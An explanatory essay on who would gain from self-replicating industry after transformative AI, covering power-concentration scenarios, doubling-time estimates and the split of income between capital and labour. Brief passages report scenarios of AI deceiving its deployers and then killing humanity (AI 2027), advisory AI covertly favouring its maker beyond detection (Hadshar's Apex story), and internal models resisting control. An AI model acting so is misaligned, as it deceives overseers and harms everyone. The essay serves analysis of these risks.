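# Who would gain from self-replicating industry: concentration of power after transformative AI

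## The scenario and the five claims it rests on

Self-replicating industry is a network of factories, mines, power plants and robots that can together build a copy of itself without human labour. No such network exists yet. Interest in it has grown because AI may come to supply the skill and judgement that machines now need from people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, sets out the basic reasoning. Until now, anyone who kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to operate them, and growth slowed. Once AI replaces human guidance and robots replace manual labour, that limit disappears, and the stock of machines can keep doubling until natural resources run short. Whoever controls the machines would then decide how to use their very large output. How much of it would reach everyone else depends on economics, politics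 and military power.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That revolution moved much of Britain's workforce from farms into factories and towns. Software that saves an office an hour a day would not qualify. Full automation, a more exact term, means that machines can do every task in production, mental and physical, at lower cost than people. Today's car plants are not fully automated, because robots weld the bodies but people fit the wiring, plan the shifts and repair the robots.

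Economists distinguish labour income, which is pay for work, from capital income, which goes to the owners of productive property. In a bakery, the bakers' wages are labour income, and what the owner of the ovens keeps after paying for wages and flour is capital income. Part of what an owner keeps may be rent, which here means income beyond what was needed to bring about the supply, earned by controlling something scarce. Someone who owns the only well in a dry village can charge far more than it costs to draw the water, and the difference is rent. A company with the only AI able to run a factory would be in a similar position.

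The controllers are the few officials and company leaders who decide what the automated industry produces. A board of directors makes a similar decision on a small scale when it chooses between a new plant and a bigger dividend, though it has to keep its staff and customers content. The wider population is everyone who is not a controller and owns little or none of the automated industry, including, for example, a retired teacher whose pension fund holds a few shares in AI companies.

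Nobody today directs anything close to most of the world's output. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives some figures. The three richest men together own about $1 trillion, while more than 800 million people get by on under $3 a day and nearly six billion live without free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, global income inequality is falling, no country earns more than about a quarter of world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year), and no company earns as much as 1%. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, roughly 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion GDP. This overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while GDP counts each good only once. A company that directed half of world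 output would be some eighty times as large by the same measure.

### The scenario

Suppose that in the 2030s one company has AI that can do the work of its engineers, buyers and managers, and robots deft enough to do everything else. It picks a stretch of desert with ore beneath it and builds a solar field, a mine, a smelter, a chip plant and a robot factory. The robots then build a second complex like it next door, and the two build two more. If each round takes a year, there are about a thousand complexes after ten years. The national government supplies the land and permits and keeps foreign spies out, and in return a few of its officials join the council that decides what the complexes make.

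Other firms buy the robots and stop hiring. Wages fall, so income tax receipts fall too, and the government comes to depend on payments from the complexes. Robots also take over much of the work of the police and the army. Rival companies and foreign governments try to build their own complexes, but they started later and with weaker AI, and the gap widens each year.

By then the council controls most of the world's industrial output and needs very little from anyone else. It uses a large part of that output to build more complexes. Much of the rest goes into rockets, factories on the Moon, fleets of armed drones, missile defences and buried command posts. Fear that a rival will reach the resources of space first, or strike before the council's defences are ready, could lead even members who are not cruel to make these choices. The population gets cheap goods, medical care and a monthly payment,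 which together take up a percent or two of the complexes' output.

Parts of this scenario already appear in company plans. In August 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, told investors that SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon and staff them largely with robots. According to Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, he spoke of reaching "1,000 times the economy of Earth", measured by the intelligence launched into space. Universe Today quotes an earlier statement in which he looked ahead to "self-growing bases on the moon". In a February 2026 post reproduced by Finviz (2026), he called Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, the first "Von Neumann machine", meaning a machine that builds copies of itself from materials it finds.

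The detailed plan is more modest than the slogans. According to Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, SpaceX told regulators it would mine lunar dust for aluminium, titanium and silicon, but ship chips and other materials from Earth, which means the factory could not copy itself. SpaceX would also need customers to pay for the satellites. The plans are good evidence that a powerful company leader wants something like self-replicating industry, but they are only weak evidence that anyone is close to having it.

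### Five claims

Put as an argument, the scenario makes five claims:

1. Industry can copy itself without human labour, and can do so fast.
2. Control of that industry begins in few hands, and rivals do not catch up.
3. The controllers no longer depend on the wider population, whether as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or customers.
4. The controllers spend the output on space expansion, weapons and fortification.
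5. The wider population's share of the gains is therefore small.

Each of the five claims can fail on its own. Machines cannot yet copy themselves without human labour. Parolari (2026), in *Elon Musk quiere fabricar un millón de robots Optimus al año*, reports that Tesla has begun to make its first commercial Optimus robots and aims for 20,000 a week in 2027, but that hands and autonomy remain hard problems. A photograph with the article shows a human technician assembling an Optimus hand. Robots may well take over that job, but a network that needs people for even a twentieth of its work must keep hiring them, so its growth depends on how many it can find. The scenario also depends on speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that output could double every few years or even months, whereas an industry that doubled once in thirty years would leave rivals and legislatures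 plenty of time to respond.

Forecasts of when machines could do all this vary widely. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that human labour would be fully automated by 2116. The respondents may have expected employers to adopt the machines slowly, but a 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that the forecasts were not very firm. The survey also predates the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026.

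Self-replicating industry could also have many owners from the start. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a world in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and open their research to each other. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 and the economy grows by as much as 100% a year. Human labour has lost nearly all its market value, but many companies in several countries have AI of similar quality, and a citizens' dividend leaves people materially comfortable. Plan A is a proposal, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. It is therefore no reason to expect a leader's advantage to erode without intervention, but it does show how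 people could lose their work and still share in the gains.

Even if the people who control self-replicating industry need no workers, they may still need votes, loyal soldiers, or cooperative judges and officials. The 80,000 Hours profile argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their power once machines do all economic and military work, and that a small group might even use AI to seize a government. That argument depends on constitutions and chains of command as much as on factories, so a country could automate its whole economy and still have rulers who answer to the public.

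The controllers' goals are harder to predict than their capabilities. They might give much of the output away, or they might spend it on luxuries, which would leave the population with as little as spending it on rockets would. The population's share could therefore be small even without an arms race or a rush into space. Some military spending would benefit the population too, since a missile shield over a country protects everyone living under it.

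A small share could also still be a large amount. One per cent of an output a thousand times today's would be ten times what the world now produces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a nation that took the resources of the solar system first could come to dominate all others without making any of them poorer in absolute terms. Hadshar accepts that most people might live in better material conditions than the richest do now while having no political say. She finds little comfort in this, because these conditions would last only as long as the powerful allowed them to.

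### A published version

Hadshar's profile includes a short, stylised story, which she presents as only one of many ways things could go. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. The AI improves its successors, progress becomes very rapid, and competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The American government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States, so it merges all the country's AI development into a classified programme, Project Fortress, under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex uses its early lead to obtain three of the council's nine seats, and also supplies its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

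By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions on military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Apex and another company, Paradox AI, plan a merger that would put 60% of the computing power for American AI under one owner. When the president proposes to block it, the council's economic models predict that doing so would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The AI systems that produced this prediction run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, in ways that less advanced models cannot detect. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. Executives of the two companies could seize the council by force but do not need to, because their systems draft most of its proposals and filter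 the news that everyone else reads.

The story is strong on how a few people might gain control and how a government might stop depending on its taxpayers, but much weaker on industry. No factory in it copies itself. If the tripling of US output starts in 2029, it amounts to growth of about 20% a year, which is extraordinary for a large economy but far slower than doubling every year. If other countries' output stayed flat, the tripling would raise the US share of world output from about a quarter to about half. The story also leaves out what the executives want to do with their power and how well ordinary people live. Apex's leaders could end up in charge of the future without lunar factories or drone fleets, whether the population is destitute or comfortable.

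### Unequal income, political power and AI takeover

Discussions of AI and power often conflate three outcomes that call for different remedies. The first is unequal income, where the owners of AI and robots receive most of the economy's income. Citizens may still have working elections and courts, which would let them vote to tax the owners. The second is concentrated political power, where a few people make all the important decisions, whatever everyone else earns. A monthly payment would ease the first problem but not the second. The third is that AI systems take control, and the people who had been in control lose their position along with everyone else.

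AI 2027, an earlier scenario from Kokotajlo's group, has two endings, which differ in whether self-replicating industry serves a committee of people or the AI itself. In one, company leaders and government officials on the committee control a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, that is loyal to them. The committee has the power to decide humanity's fate and uses it in a way that is largely good for the world. It releases the AI to the public, and a period of rapid growth and prosperity follows. In the other ending, the AI deceives the people who deploy it, waits until they have built enough robots, then kills all humans with a bioweapon and continues industrialising without them.

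In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo is less worried about job losses than about the concentration of power, and most worried about the loss of control over AI. The 80,000 Hours profile treats the last two as harder to separate, since many scenarios involve some of both. For instance, executives who leave every decision to their AI advisers may keep their titles long after they have lost any real control.

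The scenario in the five claims assumes that AI does what its owners tell it, which is a large assumption. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many staff at the two leading American developers no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that those models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. If this problem persists, takeover by AI becomes more likely. The problem could also hold the scenario back, because companies would deploy less AI and a would-be ruler would have good reason to hesitate before building an army that might not obey.

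## Factories that build factories: how it would work and how fast

In self-replicating industry, a whole supply chain copies itself. A humanoid robot contains motors, batteries, cameras and computer chips. The motors need copper wire, the wire needs a mine and a smelter, and the smelter needs a power station, which has motors and wire of its own. No single machine could do all this work, but the machines only need to be able to do it together.

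*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, describes such an array of factories. Many of the early robots would be humanoid, because most existing equipment is designed for human hands and bodies. Later robots could take whatever form suited the job.

A network of this kind grows only as fast as its slowest part. If robot factories could double in six months but power stations took three years, many of the new robots would soon have no electricity. An estimate of the doubling time, or how long a stock of machines takes to double using its own output, should therefore cover the whole network, because an estimate based on robots alone can be badly wrong.

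### Three stages

Forethought expects physical industry to speed up later than office and research work. Computer work leaves plenty of records that AI can learn from, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. A developer can also run millions of copies of a new AI system at once, but would need years to make millions of robots.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers carry cameras and microphones, and AI tells each one what to do next, redesigns the production line and coordinates large projects. Forethought multiplies three factors to estimate a total gain of about 10 times (rounded from 12). Bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best gives a factor of about 2, since studies within firms find that the best produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Running every firm as well as the top firms gives about 3. Moving office workers who have lost their jobs into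 manual work gives another 2.

The last factor looks too high. Manual workers outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker into manual work would not double the manual workforce, and many would refuse. The other two factors probably overlap, because good management is part of what makes a worker productive. A four- or fivefold gain would still be very large, but it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how well people can work, and growth would then slow again.

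In the second stage, autonomous robot factories, robots replace people one task at a time. People are left with only the tasks they are unusually good at, and eventually they do no work at all. After that, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

The third stage is manufacturing with machines not much bigger than molecules. Small things can be built faster than large ones. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can absorb material more quickly. Living cells prove that some molecular machinery works, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose version. The scenario in the five claims does not need one, because robot factories that double every year or two would be enough.

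### The first doubling

How long would the first doubling take, using today's machines but with plentiful AI to run them? Forethought makes two estimates. One treats manufacturing as a factory that makes factories, and divides the value of its capital by the value it adds in a year, which is its sales minus the materials and services it buys. For the United States in 2022:

doubling time ≈ $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2 years

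The research note prints both amounts in billions, but official statistics show that they should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the fixed assets of American manufacturers at $5.46 trillion in 2022. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2024), from the same bureau, puts their value added at $2.68 trillion. In 2023 these were $5.68 trillion and $2.84 trillion, so the ratio was again two.

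This division leaves out compounding. If new machines started work at once and all their output went into making more machines, a stock that produced about half its own value each year would double in roughly 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years.

The calculation leaves out the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing the capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought expects this to outweigh the omission. Better management by AI might also cut the time by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, Forethought estimates roughly a year or less.

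A more serious weakness is that the estimate covers only manufacturing. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from mines, power companies and railways, which generally need more capital for each dollar of value they add. Including them would lengthen the doubling time. American manufacturers also devote most of their effort to food, medicines, fuel and other products that are not machines, and a plant that makes breakfast cereal cannot easily switch to making turbines.

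The other estimate is of how quickly a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would work three times the hours, and if it were also twice as productive per hour, it would do $240,000 of work a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, and Forethought assumes $100,000. At that cost, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

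Factory costs lengthen this considerably. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory, because a manufacturer spreads the cost of a building over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot population doubled every year, it would need a complete new set of factories every year, and that share would be ten times as large. If the factory accounts for 30% of the present price, a robot would need about 15 months to earn the cost of another robot and its share of a new factory. Building quickly also costs more, and a five-month doubling would require building factories in weeks. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about one because it expects AI to replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the cost.

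It rightly gives this method less weight, because the $240,000 is a price for labour when robots are rare. Once there are hundreds of millions of them, manual work will sell for much less, and the payback period will grow even though the robots are just as good at building things.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches similar numbers by similar methods. If an automated factory can build its equivalent in two years, and three-quarters of factories are building new ones, the stock grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half. But William MacAskill, who co-wrote the paper, also works at Forethought, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Forethought itself gives both "on the order of a year" and "a few years". Past experience points to the slower end. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong,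 and their makers drew workers, materials and money from a much larger economy. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

### Later doublings and the upper limit

Producers get better with practice. On a learning curve, the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time the total quantity ever made doubles. The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% per doubling, so three doublings roughly halve it. If robots and factories became half as expensive to build, the same effort would produce twice as many, and the next doubling of their number would take half as long.

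Forethought collects estimates of how many times experience must double to halve costs. They run from 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware and from 2 to 10 for energy, with about 3 for the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips, far below the rest. The figures for the economy and chips are based on cumulative research spending as the measure of experience, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Forethought has no reliable figure for robots and uses a range of 1 to 5.

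If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The number of machines therefore grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant pace. If the doubling time halves after every five doublings instead, the same growth takes seven years. If this pattern continued forever, it would produce infinitely many machines by a fixed date, so limits on energy, materials or construction speed must eventually end it.

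The argument fits robots better than the rest of the network. Manufacturers have made so few humanoid robots that the total could quickly double several times. But so much steel, concrete and copper wire has already been made that doubling those totals would take decades at present rates. The costs of these materials would barely fall until the network was already enormous, and they could hold back everything else. Forethought recognises this problem but leaves it out of its calculation.

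Forethought uses biology to estimate the eventual limit. At 29°C a fruit fly develops from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. In theory, two flies become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of about a day. Flies may be too weak and simple to model machines that have to rebuild an economy, so Forethought adds a more cautious example, rats, whose populations double in about six weeks in good conditions. It concludes that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill return to the case for weekly doubling and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

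These animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but not how fast factories will copy themselves. Evolution doesn't necessarily produce the fastest possible design, so machines might do better. But flies and rats eat sugar, fat and protein that other organisms have already made. A factory supplied with finished motors and chips could also copy itself quickly. Duckweed, a floating plant, is a better comparison because it builds itself from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals. It can double in under 48 hours, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

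Earth can power only so many robots, which limits how far the doubling time could fall. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body, a billion times the number made so far. Extending the learning curves over that range brings the doubling time down to a few days on cautious assumptions and a few hours on middling ones. The most aggressive assumptions give less than a second, an absurd result that suggests nobody should extend the curves so far. Energy from space could later raise the limit on the number of robots.

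### What could slow it down

Construction time is the most obvious limit on the early doublings. A new power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. Companies can build many plants at the same time, but none of them adds to the next generation until it opens. Owners could avoid this delay for a while by converting car plants and other existing factories to robot production. After that, a doubling time well below a year would require much faster building methods. Permits could add delay, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a single country willing to waive them could pull ahead of the rest.

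Energy limits growth to a similar pace. A current solar panel takes very roughly a year to produce as much energy as its manufacture used, depending on the type and the climate. An industry powered only by solar could not double in much less time than that, even if it put all its energy into new panels, and it would also need energy for smelters and robots. Gas and nuclear plants could support the early growth, and thinner panels would recover the energy used to make them sooner. Duckweed's growth rate suggests that no physical law sets the one-year figure, but someone would first have to develop a faster technology.

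The total supply of minerals is unlikely to stop the first few doublings, though it would matter later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the copper needed to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar power. The panels would cover 2% of the oceans and contain about 20 billion tons of copper. Known reserves, discovered resources and estimated undiscovered resources total 6.6 billion tons, enough for about five doublings of world energy use. The Earth's crust holds thousands of times as much copper as the panels would need, but at an average concentration of 0.006%. Miners would have to process nearly 17,000 tons of ordinary rock for each ton of copper, so substitutes such as aluminium would become attractive. Opening new mines fast enough is a bigger worry than total supply, since a large mine today often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production.

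Some parts of the supply chain also depend on a single company. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines contain parts from many specialist firms. A network that could make everything else would still have to buy from ASML, so its growth would depend on how quickly ASML could expand. Robots can run on older chips, and a very capable AI might design another way to make advanced ones. But copying ASML's machines would also require copying what its suppliers make and learning skills that nobody has fully written down.

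Such unwritten skills are one of the main points on which Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has long covered robotics. They discuss when AI and its machines could survive and expand if every human died, which is a strict test of self-replicating industry. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

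Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the settings and faults of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge while these workers are still there, since chip production cannot keep up with demand. She also expects future AI to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

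They also disagree about robots. Cotra believes poor control software limits them more than poor hardware does. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem in its own right, above all the hands, which lack the sense of touch needed to grip something firmly without crushing it. He also stresses repairs, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however good its software is. Six years earlier, he reported on a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere.

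Lee's evidence is a good reason to distrust short timelines, but it comes from businesses with thin profits. A delivery robot saves a few dollars a trip, while a robot that could build chip plants would be worth far more. His other argument is stronger. He expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or mending a cable in a crawl space. People would then remain necessary for a long time, but if they did only 1% of the work, the same workforce could support a hundred times the output (between six and seven doublings). Very fast growth could therefore begin well before full automation.

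*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers an economic explanation for this last 1%. In its model, doing a task generates data that makes machines better at it, and firms automate the task when machines can do it more cheaply than people. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, machines eventually take over nearly all of them, but the share left to people shrinks more and more slowly, as a power of time. In a simple case, people who still did 10% of tasks after ten years would do 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. People would keep those tasks because they could do them for less, even though machines might be able to do them too.

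Data from one task can also help with another. For example, a robot that has learned to wire cars gets better at wiring pumps. If chains of such links connect every task, then in the model every task is eventually automated, whatever the other conditions. If the links are weak, a core of data-rich industries automates quickly while the others lag behind. Physical work could easily be among those that lag, because little data on it exists.

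This slowness assumes a fixed stock of machines. When Farboodi and colleagues allow owners to invest in more, output grows explosively, reaching infinity at a finite date in the mathematics. An industrial explosion could therefore happen even if a long tail of tasks still needed humans. But the model includes only capital and labour, not mines, land or energy supply, so it cannot show whether growth would run into the physical limits first.

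### Counting robots in late 2026

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) distinguishes between direct and replicative production of robots. Production is direct when people and their factories make the robots without needing existing robots to help, and replicative when robots do part of the work of making new ones. This distinction helps in judging today's robot industry, because direct production can turn out huge numbers of robots, as the car industry does with cars, without coming any closer to self-replication.

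Their paper gives a condition for replicative production to sustain itself:

(*r* ÷ *δ*) × e^(*Ka*) > 1

*r* is the number of new robots that each existing robot initially helps to produce per year, and *δ* is the fraction of robots that wear out each year. The last factor describes how each robot's productivity changes as the stock, *a*, grows. If *K* is zero, productivity stays the same, and the condition is only that a robot must contribute at least one replacement during its working life. For a robot that lasts ten years, that is a tenth of a robot a year. If *K* is negative, perhaps because materials become scarce, the robot population grows for a time and then levels off.

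For its main projection, the paper uses published estimates and forecasts of 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and a billion in 2050. If that trend continued without any replicative production, there would be about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. To match the human population by 2050, the number of robots would have to grow by 73.5% a year for 25 years, doubling about every 15 months.

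That is slower than the one-year doubling Forethought considers possible, but the two results are compatible. Zaccone and colleagues start from a market forecast in which people organise all the production, so their main projection cannot be used to estimate how fast robots might copy themselves. They also count only humanoids, which could be a small part of an automated economy. In a separate calculation, they find that if robots lasted ten years and began to contribute in 2050, each would need to help make about 0.13 new robots a year for robots to equal humans in number by 2100. Forethought's estimate implies at least one a year, almost eight times as many. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot represent mining, energy, chips and assembly, and that robots would have to take over each of these linked chains to be fully autonomous.

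Tesla is the most ambitious test of how quickly direct production can grow. It makes its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, and its 2027 target would come to just over a million robots a year. In the projection by Zaccone and colleagues, the whole world has only about 626,000 humanoids in 2030. If Tesla came anywhere near its target, the forecasts behind that projection would be far too low. Costs would probably fall too. Raising cumulative production from about 100,000 humanoids to 1.1 million takes about three and a half doublings. If robots followed the solar learning curve, that would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $46,000.

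The target is still only an ambition, and a robot that comes off the line is not necessarily useful. Tesla still has trouble with the hands and with the data it needs to train the robots for unfamiliar work. It may be able to build many robots before it solves either problem, and they could still earn money by carrying boxes. Cotra and Lee agree that the number of humanoids is worth watching, along with their cost, reliability and skill. Cotra would also like someone to map the whole chain behind AI, from mines to chip plants, and track how many people it still needs. She guesses tens of millions. A fall in that number would be better evidence of self-replicating industry than a million robots with hands, if people had assembled them.

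## How income would divide between workers and owners

Wages have risen for two centuries, in large part because machines multiplied. A farm with ten labourers and one tractor gains a lot from a second tractor. An eleventh tractor would stand idle unless the farmer found another driver, so farmers with plenty of tractors compete for drivers and pay them more. Each extra tractor also earns its owner less than the last. As long as machines need people, more capital raises wages and lowers the return on capital.

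Self-replicating industry could break this link, because its tractors would drive themselves. The owners' share of income would then depend mainly on how easily machines can replace people.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, to measure how readily firms substitute machines for workers. Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, *σ* is 0.5. If they use 20% more, *σ* is 2.

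The constant-elasticity production function shows how output depends on capital and labour when *σ* stays the same:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *a*) × *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour, each measured as a multiple of its starting amount, and *a* is capital's starting share of income. If workers and machines each earn what one more of them would add to output, the formula gives a simple rule for dividing the income:

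capital income ÷ labour income = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (*K* ÷ *L*)^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)

Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so that owners receive half as much as workers, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' income falls from 1/2 to 1/200 and capital's share drops to about 0.5%. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 1/2, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and capital's share reaches about 83%. With an elasticity of 1, capital's share stays at a third.

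| Elasticity | Capital's share after 100-fold growth | Output | Wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times | 40 times |

Wages rise in every row. They roughly double when workers end up with almost all the income, and quadruple when workers end up with a sixth of it, because output grows much more in the second case. Pay can therefore rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the first row, where the elasticity is low, owners would have 100 times as many machines but collect 98% less from them in total, so nobody would build that much capital.

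### The argument that owners will receive nearly everything

The economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI will push the elasticity above 1 and capital's share towards 100%. The essay reworks an argument by the French economist Thomas Piketty, who wrote in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns, and that only strong redistribution or shocks such as large wars interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel think this will probably be true in the future, although they think Piketty was wrong about the past.

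They argue that he was wrong about the past because his account needs an elasticity above 1, and most evidence puts it below. In 2019, Knoblach and colleagues reviewed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Studies of individual firms and industries find that the return on capital drops quickly as more of it becomes available. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as in the first row of the table.

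Trammell and Patel also use inventors' choices of what to work on as evidence. If a country had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better, so inventors would concentrate on the robots. In fact, inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarce input. Growth rates also suggest this. If machines had been able to multiply without more workers, each improvement in them would have permanently raised the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady pace.

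Piketty's contrary evidence comes from two countries in one unusual period, which is not enough to outweigh the other evidence. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share of income should have risen, but it dipped. However, both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the pattern reverses when housing is excluded and depreciation and prices are handled properly.

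Trammell and Patel's next premise is that AI and robots will eventually stop labour from limiting production, though they do not say when. This can hold even if people keep some jobs, as long as machines are plentiful and everything people make has a machine-made alternative that buyers consider fairly close.

The 2,419 past estimates of the elasticity are strong evidence against Piketty's account of history, but they cannot test this premise. They measure how well machines such as looms, lathes and office computers replaced people, and all of those machines needed people to run them. The elasticity depends on what the machines of a period can do, so it could change a great deal when the machines change, and the past estimates provide almost no evidence about robots that can build and repair one another.

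If the premise is true, an extra robot no longer needs an extra worker to be useful, however many robots there already are. Owners keep adding robots while the number of people hardly changes, so nearly all income ends up going to the owners. In a later essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell compares people in such an economy to Italians today, who can earn a good living even though the rest of the world, with far more people, earns far more in total.

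Workers' share of income in the United States has fallen, which fits the direction of this argument. Workers received 52.8% of business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Workers' share has also fallen across the whole economy. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the first year since 1929 in which pay and benefits made up less than half of national income.

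AI is unlikely to explain most of this decline, which began long before companies had useful AI. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr finds "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. The figures also do not show that the elasticity has passed 1. Trammell suggests that the owners' extra income is largely a reward for finding new uses for capital, and that without new inventions, accumulating more capital would still lower capital's share of income. But if AI also did the inventing, he thinks capital might already replace labour easily enough for capital's share to keep rising.

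### Would owners ever stop building?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but disputes that it would approach 100%. People build machines only while the return covers depreciation (the value the machines lose each year) plus the extra return savers want for postponing their spending. If the return falls below that sum at any stock of capital, however large, building stops and workers keep part of the income. A capital share near 100% therefore requires returns to stay above that sum forever.

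With an elasticity of 1 or less, the return on capital in the formula sinks towards zero, so building must stop unless technology keeps improving. With a higher elasticity, the return sinks only to a floor. In the example above, let the starting stock of capital be worth one year's output. The return is then 33% at first, and with an elasticity of 2 it never falls below about 11%:

lowest return = *a*² × (starting output ÷ starting capital) = (1/3)² × 1 ≈ 11%

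If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want a 4% return, machines must earn 9% a year to be worth building. They always earn more than that, so owners keep building and capital's share of income approaches 100%. If machines lose 20% a year instead, they must earn 24%, and owners stop expanding once capital per worker has tripled, with capital's share at 46%.

Workers do much worse when the total cost is just above the lowest return. When the elasticity is 2, capital's final share of income equals the lowest return divided by the total cost. At a cost of 12%, building eventually stops, as Albrecht says it should, but by then capital receives 93% of income.

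The example favors Trammell and Patel in one way, because it starts with too little capital. Rich countries own capital worth several years of output. If the starting stock were worth three years' output, the lowest return would be only 3.7%, and even a cost of 9% would stop further building once capital's share reached 41%. For the share to keep rising, substitution would have to be easy and the machines would also have to produce far more for their cost than today's capital does.

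Self-replicating industry might do that. Albrecht illustrates the threshold for advanced AI hardware with 30% depreciation plus 3% impatience, or 33%. A fully automated network that produced half its own value each year, as American manufacturing does today, would easily exceed that threshold. If including mines, power stations and railways lowered the figure to a quarter, the network would fall short. How fast industry can copy itself therefore matters for the division of income as well as for growth.

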